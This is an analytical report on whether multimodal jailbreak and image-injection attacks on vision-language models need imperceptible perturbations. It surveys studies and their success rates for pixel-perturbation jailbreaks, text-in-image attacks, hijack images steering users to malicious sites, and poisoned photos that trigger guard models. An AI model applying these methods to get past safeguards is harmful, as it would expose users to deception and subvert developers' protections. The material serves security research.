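# When imperceptibility matters in threat models for multimodal jailbreaks

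## How these attacks work and where the small-change rule came from

A multimodal jailbreak is an input, made at least partly of images or sound, that gets an AI model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Much of the research on such inputs requires that a person not be able to notice anything wrong with the picture or recording. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) write at the start of *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* that jailbreaks through the vision channel typically rely on imperceptible perturbations. A perturbation is a change to the pixels of an existing image or the samples of an existing recording, which the attacker usually finds by optimisation.

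Whether the condition makes sense depends on the threat model: who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. The condition is older than the models researchers now apply it to. It comes from work on image classifiers, where it served a different purpose.

### From pixels to tokens

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called an embedding, so images must be converted to the same form. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, a projector (a small trained network) maps those lists into the language model's embedding space, and the language model receives the image and text tokens in one sequence.

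LLaVA-1.5, an open model that attack studies often use, takes a 336 by 336 pixel image. Its encoder produces a 24 by 24 grid of patches, or 576 tokens, and a two-layer projector passes them to the language model, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). Gemma 3, an open model from Google, takes an 896 by 896 pixel image, divides it into 4,096 patches, and averages these down to 256 tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains.

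*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) calls the results "soft" tokens. Unlike a typed word, which must come from a fixed vocabulary, a soft token need not match any word, and it changes smoothly as the pixels change. Every step from pixel to answer is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate which way to change each pixel to make the wanted answer more likely, change all the pixels slightly, and repeat. Text can't be adjusted gradually like this because there are no intermediate values between tokens.

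The same study compared text attacks with image attacks. The attacker tried to make the model produce a toxic phrase, and an attempt counted as a success if the target words appeared anywhere in the output, which is a lax test. Against Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid such output, the better of two existing text attacks could alter up to 30 tokens and succeeded at most 8% of the time. To check whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2, an older model, in which a brute-force search had already found an input that worked. The better attack solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could alter ten times as many tokens. The text attacks were weak, so their failure was poor evidence of safety. Image attacks succeeded every time on each VLM tested, within 500 steps. These VLMs were small open models from 2023, and the attacker had full access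 to them.

### Attackers, access and three sorts of picture

Strictly speaking, a jailbreak is an attack by the model's own user. In prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material the model reads for its user, so that the model serves the attacker instead of the user. Carlini and colleagues already distinguished malicious users from malicious third parties. This report calls the two settings user-as-attacker and third-party injection.

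Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internals, including its weights, and can compute the gradients that the pixel method needs. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that even this attacker knows something about the target, since anyone attacking an image model knows at least that it takes pixels. A black-box attacker can optimise the image on a similar model whose internals are available, then try it on the target. If it works there too, the attack transfers.

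Attackers use three kinds of image. The first is a perturbed photograph, an ordinary picture overlaid with a pattern of small changes. The second is a picture of readable text. FigStep, for example, renders the forbidden request as lettering in an image. Its average attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result, as each study defines it) was 82.5% on six open VLMs, according to the survey of earlier work in *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026). The third kind is an image built from scratch. Carlini and colleagues started from random pixels, and the result of such a process need not resemble a photograph. Attackers can also mix methods. HADES, also covered in the *VisInject* survey, combines lettering, generated harmful pictures and a perturbation.

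Liu and Lao's design shows why someone might prefer one sort to another. An honest user asks an innocent question about an image, and the attacker controls only the image's pixels. The first stage builds an image from scratch that pushes several open models towards a chosen phrase. This image works as a signal but looks obviously fake, so a second stage converts it into faint noise and adds the noise to a real photograph, but this partly erases the phrase.

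A limit on the size of a change naturally applies only to the perturbed photograph, because only it has an original to measure the change against.

### What the norm bound permits

The usual limit is a norm bound, a cap on the size of the perturbation. A colour image stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. Under a bound of 8/255 in the maximum norm, written L∞, no value may change by more than 8, so a value of 128 may end anywhere from 120 to 136.

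A 336 by 336 colour image has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 such values, and the bound lets all of them move at once. Engineers often express the total damage as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square error)

In the worst case, every value moves the full 8 levels, the error is 8, and the PSNR is about 30 dB. The worst case is about 24 dB at 16/255 and about 48 dB at 1/255. A higher PSNR means a cleaner image, and doubling the bound lowers the worst-case PSNR by roughly 6 dB. Liu and Lao measured about 25.2 dB at 16/255, slightly better than the worst case, as expected when some values change by less than the limit. PSNR depends on the size of the errors but not on where they fall in the picture, so it is at best a rough guide to what a person sees.

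*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why a change of 8 levels can be enough to affect a model's output, using only a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are *n* values and the weights have average magnitude *m*, an attacker who moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε*mn*. The shift grows with *n*, even though the cap on each value stays the same. For the 338,688 values above and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 10,600 *m*, as much as moving about 10,600 values across the whole range from dark to bright. Random noise of the same size does very little because its pushes mostly cancel.

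The reasons for choosing a particular limit have little to do with stealth. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that because an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, a classifier should not respond to smaller differences. Basart's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), reports that the later figure of 8/255 became standard because larger perturbations could change the label that a human annotator would give. The thesis also describes norms as a proxy for human perceptual distance and the limit itself as somewhat arbitrary.

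The bound stood in for "nobody notices", and it also guaranteed that the right answer had not changed, so that a different output from the classifier counted as an error. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the second reason when they explain the rule: swapping a cat for a dog is not an interesting attack on a cat detector. They add that jailbreaks have no such right answer to preserve, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the input was. If they are right, as seems clear for a plain request for forbidden material, then only the first reason can justify the bound when researchers apply it to VLMs.

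### From spam to ostriches

People were fooling classifiers well before anyone measured the size of a perturbation. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get a junk email past a linear spam filter. The changes only had to leave the message readable. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then covered the pictures in visible noise. The pictures did not have to pass for untouched photographs, because the spammers only needed to get the advertisement delivered.

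Small changes became the standard object of study through *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were studying what image classifiers had learned, rather than security. They asked how little one has to change a picture before the network gives it a chosen wrong label. For an image *x* and a target label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* such that the classifier assigns *l* to *x* + *r*, with all pixel values staying in the legal range. They minimized the size of the change without assuming that any attacker was restricted to small ones.

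"Intriguing properties of neural networks" showed that very small changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. In one test, altered versions of a varied set of pictures made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label them all as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 levels on the 0-to-255 scale used for pixel values. The paper called such inputs adversarial examples.

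In an experiment with handwritten digits, they also found that images built to fool one network can fool another, an effect called transfer. They trained two networks of the same shape on separate halves of the data and built images that fooled the first one every time. These images caused errors on the second network in 5.9% of cases, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they increased the distortion from 0.062 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of the new size. So even this first study gave an attacker without access to the target a reason to make larger changes.

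Biggio and Roli list the idea that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed as the main misconception about such attacks. The smallest change that flips a label is the right thing to compute when studying how sensitive a network is. But an attacker with some freedom to alter the input will normally use all of it to push the classifier as far towards the wrong answer as possible. The idea has persisted, though. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small perturbation.

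### Five sets of rules for the attacker

The most thorough challenge came from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They included Ian Goodfellow, who had also worked on the 2013 and 2014 papers. They counted well over fifty recent papers on defences that used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn image, may alter it within a norm bound, and wins if the classifier errs. Many gave security as their motive. To work out which real attackers follow these rules, Gilmer and colleagues described five "action spaces", each a set of inputs that an attacker might be free to submit.

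| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, altered so slightly that a person comparing it with the original cannot tell them apart | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for an ordinary input | A disguised face at a guarded entrance |
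| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or payload | Spam, working malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In each example, what the attacker can get away with depends on the people who see the content. The pirate streaming a boxing match has to get past software that matches streams against the copyrighted broadcast. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with odd cropping or a filmed television screen. Someone who posts intimate pictures of another person to harass them faces the same kind of software, and the pictures must still show that person clearly, but the people who come across them neither help nor hinder the attacker.

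At the guarded entrance, cameras compare visitors with a list of banned faces, while guards who don't know those faces watch for strange behaviour. The guards will accept any disguise that looks like a real, uncovered face, because they have no original to compare it with. Without the guards, the attack is unconstrained.

A second non-suspicious case, in which an advertisement or voicemail contains hidden commands for a voice assistant, was less convincing. It requires a listener in the room whose suspicion matters to the attacker, and an assistant that does not confirm the command aloud. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker who does not mind the spoken confirmation has little reason to mind a strange-sounding command.

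"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling example of a real product, service or system in which it made sense to limit attackers to indistinguishable perturbations. Subtlety does help attackers, for instance by giving them deniability or delaying discovery, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from another picture. The scenarios proposed in the literature were not compelling either. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a driver who wants to defeat a traffic camera can buy a clear spray that overexposes the number plate. A forged cheque has to survive a bank teller's inspection, so ordinary forgery may well work better than a trick aimed at the scanner.

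They also tested how well a defence built for the standard rules works outside them. They used the best defence then known for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks within its norm bound. When they altered background pixels freely and left the digit legible, its accuracy fell to zero. Even drawing a line at random across the image produced an error after a median of six tries.

This is strong evidence that norm-bounded robustness had become disconnected from security, but weaker evidence that no attacker will ever need to make imperceptible changes. The paper calls its scenarios sketches and allows that a realistic case may still emerge. Goodfellow added in a footnote that research on small perturbations can be useful basic science. The paper also dates from 2018 and mostly considers systems that classify or match an input, such as filters, face recognition and malware detectors.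 It does not consider an assistant that reads web pages, screenshots and email attachments on someone's behalf and then acts on them.

The viewers, guards and tellers in these examples are observers, meaning people or systems that might notice the attack. For such assistants, it is still an open question who the observer is. It could be a user, a bystander, a moderator or a software filter, and how small the change has to be depends on which. A person who uploads a doctored picture to jailbreak a chatbot may be the only human who ever sees it. A picture planted on a web page for other people's assistants might be seen by the page's owner or the user, checked by an automated scanner, or not seen at all, and few of these observers would have the original to compare it with.

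## The case that a malicious user need not hide the attack

In the user-as-attacker setting, the person who uploads the picture chose or built it and wants the forbidden answer. Hiding the change to the picture helps an attacker when someone else might notice it and stop the attack. In the simplest version of this setting, the user is alone with the model, so nobody else is there to notice.

The argument also bears on how researchers test models. A norm bound can only reduce an attacker's options, since an attacker without one can still use every image that satisfies it. If malicious users do not keep to the bound, a test that enforces it may miss attacks they would use, and a defence that passes the test may fail against them. Gilmer and colleagues made this criticism of research on image classifiers in 2018, using the example of people who tolerate a distorted picture to watch a pirated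 boxing match. The criticism seems stronger for jailbreaks, because the malicious user creates the distortion and so has even less reason to object to it.

Malicious users work under constraints that don't directly limit how strange a picture may look. Many cannot inspect the model they are attacking, and each failed attempt takes time and may draw attention.

### Starting from noise

In the threat model section of their 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues wrote that an attack does not need to be "stealthy" when the user is the attacker. A malicious third party might face stricter constraints, but the paper does not specify any.

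In their own experiments, they instead wanted to find the worst that aligned models could do, so they accepted any input that produced the target output and mostly did not model a particular attacker. They still expected the attacks to be practical in both settings.

Carlini and colleagues started their image attacks from random pixels and ran them under a bound they describe as arbitrarily large. The average distortion (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) still ranged only from 0.86 on LLaVA to 3.91 on LLaMA Adapter, another open VLM. They reported these small distances to show how easy the attack was, and added that there was no inherent reason to minimise distortion. Their images also show that a small perturbation does not make an image inconspicuous, since they were random static from the start and would have looked odd to anyone.

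### The price of a bound in 2023

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, ran the same attack with and without a bound on pixel changes, which helps show how much an attacker loses by accepting one. They wanted a single image that would make a model obey any harmful request that followed it. With full access to the model, they optimised the image for 5,000 steps to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences they had collected. The bounded versions began as a picture of a panda, and no pixel value could change by more than 16, 32 or 64 levels. The unbounded version began as random noise and could take any legal pixel values. The loosest bound hardly required stealth, since 64 levels is a quarter of the whole range and gives a worst-case PSNR of about 12 dB.

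They then paired each image with 1,225 text prompts from a benchmark designed to draw out toxic continuations. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, detected at least one of six toxic attributes.

| Limit on the image | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 61.3 | 30.3 |
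| 32/255 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 52.3 |
| 64/255 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 51.5 |
| Unbounded | 66.0 | 55.7 | 50.6 |

Compared with no bound, the tightest bound, 16/255, lowered the attack's score by 12.4 percentage points on MiniGPT-4 and 20.3 on LLaVA. On InstructBLIP, the attack scored highest under the tightest bound, but its lead over the unbounded attack was only 5.6 points, and repeated runs varied by 4 or 5.

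An unbounded attack can do worse than a bounded one, even though the unbounded attacker is allowed to submit the bounded image. This is probably because of the search. The two kinds of attack started from different pictures, and the optimiser worked on the 66 sentences, not on the prompts that Qi and colleagues later used for scoring. A real attacker could make all four images and keep the best.

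In a second test, people judged ten MiniGPT-4 answers to each of 40 harmful instructions. Requests for disinformation succeeded 48.9% of the time with the ordinary picture, 58.9% with a bound of 16/255 and 91.1% without a bound. The bound made little difference for violence and crime, where the rates were 50.1% with the ordinary picture, 80.0% with the bound and 84.0% without it. The effect of the bound therefore depended on the model and the request. These were small open models that already complied often without an attack, and the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

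Qi and colleagues also tried a text version of the attack, with 32 optimised tokens in place of the picture. They put no stealth constraint on the tokens because they wanted the text to be as potent as possible. The same reasoning applies to pictures, since a user who can paste in gibberish can also upload a strange image.

The attacker's freedom to make visible changes also matters for defence. Some defences against adversarial examples train a model to resist changes within a small bound, or prove that it does. Qi and colleagues point out that a jailbreaker's perturbations need not be imperceptible, so the small bounds these methods assume no longer apply.

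Because one image worked with many different requests, they warned that it could spread over the internet and that people with no technical skill could use it. Someone who downloads a jailbreak image to use it is another malicious user, and has no more reason than its maker to care how it looks. Its appearance starts to matter if it sits on a site whose moderators would remove it. The image then has to be non-suspicious, but it does not have to be indistinguishable from the original, because the moderators do not have the original to compare it with, unless the attacker chose a photograph so familiar that they could look it up. If the image reaches honest users whose assistants read it, the case becomes third-party injection.

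Sharing an image also tends to compress it. *StructBreak* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use structurally complex images, notes that compression and other preprocessing can disrupt faint adversarial noise. Someone who wants an attack to keep working after the image is shared may therefore prefer a more robust signal to a fainter one.

### Readable text and composed scenes

Pictures of lettering and generated scenes have no original image, so a norm bound cannot apply to them, but they can still work well as attacks. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 972 requests from an existing benchmark as text alone and as text with a picture. Refusals of the unsafe requests were lower with a picture, by 26.02 percentage points on GPT-5.4-mini, 22.12 on Gemini 3 Flash and an average of 31.61 on four open models.

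Zhang, Li and colleagues checked whether the picture version was simply vaguer, which could have led the models to miss what the user wanted. They had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash compare the pairs, and both rated at least 97% of the unsafe pairs as expressing the same intent. They also cite earlier work in which just attaching a blank image, which has no content to conceal, could get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

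Wang, Li and colleagues, in *IDEATOR* (2025), used a second VLM to simulate the malicious user. It wrote a text prompt and a description for an image generator, then revised both after seeing the target's reply, with up to 21 attempts at each goal. On 100 harmful goals it succeeded 94% of the time against MiniGPT-4, after an average of 5.34 queries. Qi and colleagues' method, which unlike IDEATOR needs access to the model's internals, reached 68% on the same goals. The comparison somewhat favours IDEATOR, because it adapts to each goal while the other method uses one fixed image. A harder set of prompts generated with IDEATOR succeeded 46.31% of the time against GPT-4o and 19.65% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models that their developers have since replaced.

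Newer attacks of this kind also have high reported success rates. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, combined text and image tactics and averaged 95.48% against five mainstream models. Wang, He and colleagues, in *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (2026), spread readable requests across video frames and tested them on models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. In most of these studies, the wording changes along with the picture, so the success rates reflect the combined effect of both. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) raises this problem about the mixed attack HADES. It also excludes gradient-based attacks from its controlled comparison because they need more access than a user of a hosted model has.

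*StructBreak* reports that plain lettering has become much less successful on models such as GPT-5, as text recognition has improved and developers have added defences. It instead uses another kind of visible image, which embeds the request in a complicated structure. Perturbations can evidently still compete with visible attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, describe a norm-bounded attack that beat FigStep, the older lettering method, by 24.69 points on GPT-5.6 and 27.34 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This does not undermine the argument that a malicious user need not hide the attack, which is that such a user may pick whichever attack works, and may drop the bound from a perturbation whenever that helps.

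### When the service is watching

A service that hosts a model might screen uploads and ban accounts, and its staff might read conversations that a filter has flagged. Do any of these measures mean that a malicious user has to make the attack imperceptible after all?

Safety filters do limit which images a malicious user can submit. *Dressed in Authority* (2026) includes this limit in its threat model, on the grounds that explicit lettering and unnatural artefacts make an image easier for filters to catch. Its malicious user therefore submits harmful pairs of text and image that look natural. This amounts to requiring that the input be non-suspicious to software. The image does not need to be indistinguishable from an original, because the filter has no original to compare it with. Indistinguishability might not help the attacker anyway, since software may detect noise that people cannot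 see.

Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, a defence similar to a filter, which adds noise to an uploaded image and then restores it with an image generator. On MiniGPT-4, DiffPure reduced the unbounded attack's rate from 66.0% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as with no attack. The rate for the 16/255 image was still between 37.5% and 49.8%, depending on the setting. A user facing such a defence might therefore do better with the fainter image, although neither attack had been adapted to the defence. They would choose it because it survives the processing, regardless of how it looks to a person. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the filter.

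Bans mainly penalize failed attempts. If a service closes accounts after a number of refused or flagged requests, a method that needs five or six tries per success becomes less attractive, and the attacker will want one that works the first time or that they can rehearse on another model. A realistic test would therefore limit the number of attempts. Keeping pixel changes small does little to prevent a ban, because the service can act on the typed request or on the answer.

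A human reviewer would normally see the whole exchange. In Qi and colleagues' attack, the harmful instruction is in plain text next to the image, so a reviewer could recognise the misuse without looking at the picture. If the request is instead written in the image, the reviewer can read it there. A composed scene with an indirect question might seem innocent, but the reviewer could still read the forbidden answer. An invisible perturbation could hide the method, which has some value to the attacker because a developer who does not know why the model complied will find the flaw harder to fix. Even for that purpose, the picture only has to look ordinary, because the reviewer has no original to compare it with.

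### What recent papers ask of the image

Many jailbreak papers still require perturbations to be small. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a given that attackers must restrict the perturbation to keep it imperceptible. The same passage notes that a larger perturbation budget makes jailbreaking easier, so attackers who follow this rule make their own task harder.

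Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, replaced the hard cap with a penalty. Their optimiser minimises

total loss = mean squared pixel change + *c* × attack loss

where the attack loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce a set of harmful sentences. A larger *c* gives the attack more weight and the resemblance to the original less. On the toxicity benchmark that Qi and colleagues used, this gave 69.2% on BLIP-2 and 66.4% on MiniGPT-4, against 62.8% and 48.5% for an ordinary attack at 16/255.

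Mia and Amini call the resulting images imperceptible, but they did not test this on people, and their own measurements give reason for doubt. They used two metrics meant to predict how different two images look. Structural similarity (SSIM) gives identical images a score of 1, while LPIPS, which compares images through a neural network's internal features, gives them 0. On BLIP-2, their supposedly subtler attack altered the picture more than the 16/255 attack by both measures. Their image scored 0.474 on SSIM and 0.628 on LPIPS, while the 16/255 image scored 0.598 and 0.478.

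The paper does not name anyone who would inspect the image for signs of an attack. A further test put 150 transport questions to the models, including one about how to roll through stop signs without being caught by traffic cameras. The share of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 30.00% to 75.33% on BLIP-2 and from 46.67% to 84.67% on MiniGPT-4. The person asking about the cameras is surely the person who wants the answer, and would not mind visible noise in the image.

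The mismatch is sharper in *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Its threat model limits the attacker to what a user can submit and mentions no one else who would see the image, yet the attack still keeps the perturbation within 8/255. Where a benchmark supplies no pictures, Li, Cao and colleagues generate the starting image from the harmful request. The bound then keeps the final image close to a picture that illustrates a forbidden request, which does not obviously help the attacker avoid suspicion.

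*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) treats jailbreaking as one of several uses for a bounded perturbation. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) restricts the optimiser for a different reason, to help one image work on models the attacker has never seen.

| Paper | Attacker | Constraint on the image | Justification |
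|---|---|---|---|
| *Attention!* (2025) | Has the model's internals | 4, 8 or 16/255 | Imperceptibility |
| Mia and Amini (2025) | Has the model's internals; role not stated | Penalty on mean squared change | Imperceptibility, with no observer named |
| Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) | Simulated user, queries only | No norm bound | None needed |
| *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) | No access to the target; trains on open models | Restricted search space | Transfer to unseen models |
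| Wang, He and colleagues (2026) | User, queries only | No norm bound | None needed |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | User, queries only | 8/255 | Imperceptibility |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) | With or without the model's internals | Norm bound | Imperceptibility |
| *Dressed in Authority* (2026) | User, queries only | Text and image must look natural | Image safety filters |

Two of these four papers justify the constraint by imperceptibility, which restates the requirement without explaining whom the attacker has to evade. The sample is small and was not drawn at random, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field. *Attention!* has the strongest justification of the four, because some of its other uses, such as making a model generate needlessly long output, could plausibly target someone else's session. The two constraints justified more specifically, by transfer and by filters,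 do not require that a person be unable to tell the altered image from the original.

Liu and Lao, by contrast, assume the attacker is an outsider. Their limit of 16/255 is as loose as any in the table, but they present it as one of two constraints that make the attack realistic. The other is that the user does not collaborate, so their threat model includes someone who might notice something wrong and would have a reason to stop.

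## The case that an outsider's attack must look harmless

In third-party injection, an honest user often decides whether the model sees the attacker's picture, which they may have received by email or found on a website. If the picture looks wrong, they may delete it or report it. If they upload it anyway, its odd appearance gives them a reason to doubt the model's answer. This user can stop the attack and would want to, whereas a malicious user working alone has no such observer to deceive.

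Researchers had studied attacks by third parties less than attacks by users when *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 attacks on VLMs. The attacker was the user in ten of them, a third party in three, and either in one. The survey still describes adversarial perturbations as difficult for people to perceive, whoever the attacker is.

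Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, make the strongest case for hiding changes to an image. They altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause serious birth defects, so that models would identify it as a prenatal supplement. ChatGPT told the user that the drug was safe during pregnancy, and five of the six other models they tried gave the same answer every time. The models' answers followed their rules and matched what they perceived. Zhang and colleagues argue that imperceptibility "itself is the property that enables harm", because the user gets no sign that the model is responding to a different picture. They distinguish these attacks from jailbreaks and prompt injections, but the same reasoning applies to a picture that contains hidden instructions.

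### A change of one brightness level

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, chose their limits with this honest user in mind, allowing changes of at most 1/255 (a single brightness level) or 4/255. They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open VLM with 9 billion parameters, with access to its weights. The model captioned photographs, and an attack succeeded only if the output contained the attacker's full caption.

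One caption told the reader to reset their password. With 500 optimisation steps, the attack produced it for 51.66% of images at 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. A longer caption, about a person suffering severe side effects after vaccination, appeared for 4% of images at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255. The low figures are partly due to the number of optimisation steps. In a separate test on 100 images at 1/255, success rose from 56% after 500 steps to 83% after 5,000.

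OpenFlamingo can also take captioned example pictures before the one it has to describe. At 1/255, the password caption succeeded 86% of the time if the attacker could also alter four such examples, and 53.2% of the time if the attacker could alter only the picture to be described. The lower figure is more relevant because an outsider would rarely control the examples.

An attacker who only wants to spoil the caption has an easier job. Schlarmann and Hein scored captions by their similarity to human-written ones. The average score fell from 84 to 9.6 when the attack could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range, and to 1.7 at 4/255. Captions shuffled at random between pictures scored about 3.

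They name harms including links to malicious websites, fraud, and false news, for instance when a publisher uses a model to write articles from pictures. They argue that people will believe a false caption because the model is usually reliable and the picture looks normal. They also mention visually impaired people who rely on a model to describe their surroundings, but this example fits the argument less well, since someone who cannot inspect the picture would not notice a large change either.

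Schlarmann and Hein did not test whether viewers notice the changes, although at 1/255 they plausibly would not. Even if the change to the picture is invisible, a sighted user might well wonder why horses in a field are captioned with a request to reset a password.

### What the first injection studies required

Earlier in 2023, *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues) described the user as the carrier of the attack. Even a chatbot with no internet access is exposed, because its user may give it a picture from a marketing email, a photograph from a job applicant's CV or a voice message.

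They first tried writing the instruction on the picture or speaking it in the recording, but this failed on LLaVA and PandaGPT, the two small open models they tested. They then optimised perturbations with full access to the models. They set no limit on the size of the change and "did not aim for stealthiness", though they noted that some results looked like processing artefacts in an unimportant part of the picture. They did want the picture to keep its content so that the model could still answer the user's questions about it. The paper gives worked examples but no success rates.

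Schlarmann and Hein objected that honest users would notice unbounded perturbations. But one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' two attacks produced a more obvious sign. It made the model state the attacker's instruction in its first reply, so that the instruction stayed in the conversation and steered later replies. The user could read the instruction there, however faint the perturbation was. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledged that the instruction was visible and suggested paraphrasing it.

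Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, compared several limits on the attacker and gave a practical reason for each. They attacked a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, again with full access to the model. In one test, the image had to make the model answer any question with a specific sentence directing the user to a malicious website. They required an exact match, partly because a garbled answer might make the user suspicious.

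| Limit on the attacker | Situation it represents | Tightest setting that worked | Next setting tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The attacker controls the whole image | 100% | – |
| Norm bound | A person has to be tricked into sending the image to the model | 94% at 4/255 | 0% at 2/255 |
| Fixed patch | The attacker controls one area of a web page that an assistant views in screenshots | 95% with a 60-pixel square, 7% of the image | 0% with a 40-pixel square |
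| Moving patch | As above, but the attacker cannot choose where the area appears | 98% with a 160-pixel square, 51% of the image | 0% with a 120-pixel square |

Only the norm bound concerns whether a person would notice the change. The patches represent the part of the image the attacker can change, and the pixels inside them could take any values. Bailey and colleagues also tested jailbreaks under a norm bound, but said the unconstrained version was the most relevant for jailbreaks.

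Bailey and colleagues' attack failed completely at a perturbation limit of 1/255, where Schlarmann and Hein's password caption had worked about half the time. The two studies used different models and different tasks. Schlarmann and Hein always gave OpenFlamingo the same short prompt, whereas Bailey and colleagues tested each image on 1,000 instructions it had not been trained on. The second test is closer to a real attack, because an outsider usually does not know what the user will ask.

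How much the bound weakens the attack depends on the attacker's goal. Bailey and colleagues also tried to make the model answer questions as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. Without a bound, 85% of its answers fitted the false story, compared with 70% at 64/255, 40% at 32/255 and 5% at 8/255. An outsider with a goal like this has almost no attack within 8/255, but may have a good one if a more visibly altered image is acceptable. None of the images Bailey and colleagues built worked on models other than those used to build them, which limits what we can conclude about hosted assistants.

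### Images that strangers have to choose

In the studies above, the attacker can pick a victim and send them the picture. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who cannot do this. The attacker's target is a guard model, a separate model that screens requests before they reach the main one. The attacker wants it to reject innocent requests so that people lose trust in the service. A competing company might want this.

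The attack has three stages. First, the attacker uses an optimiser to perturb photographs of everyday things, such as landscapes and pets, so that the guard model's internal representation of each photograph moves towards those of many unsafe images. This makes rejection depend less on the text submitted with the photograph, which the attacker cannot know in advance. Second, the attacker posts the photographs on social media, image-sharing sites or open collections. Third, strangers download them and use them in ordinary requests, for example to remove a background. The guard model then reports violence or sexual content that isn't there.

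The attacker has no control after the second stage. A single rejected request does little damage, so many strangers have to choose these photographs over others and keep passing them on. A photograph with visible noise can fail even if nobody suspects an attack, because people will prefer a better one. The attacker therefore needs pictures that people want to use, which is a stricter requirement than for a picture in a CV.

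Shi and colleagues gave the attacker full access to four open guard models and tested them with requests that a language model had written to resemble those of real users. At 8/255, the guards wrongly rejected between 70.4% and 80.6% of the requests, depending on the guard and the set of photographs. At 16/255, the range was 75.6% to 85.9%. Doubling the bound added about 5 points at most, so this attacker loses little by choosing the fainter version. The attack also partly survived the kinds of processing that pictures undergo online. On one guard model, ordinary JPEG compression lowered the rate at 8/255 from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing lowered it to 61.4%.

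An image built for one guard model worked on another less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues see this as an advantage for a competitor, whose own filter would keep working. But it also means the attacker needs even more strangers, because they must happen to use a service with the guard model the image was built for.

Shi and colleagues justify the norm bound by saying that users must not detect tampering and that the photographs must keep circulating. Both reasons are sound within limits. But they describe the altered photographs as indistinguishable from the clean ones, which the strangers in their scenario never see. They also did not show the altered photographs to viewers.

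### The missing original

An outsider's picture must look harmless to the victim, but that doesn't mean it must be indistinguishable from the original. The victim would need both versions to compare them, and in most of these scenarios they only ever see the one the attacker supplies. Someone who opens a job application can judge whether the photograph looks normal, but not whether its pixels have changed since the applicant took it.

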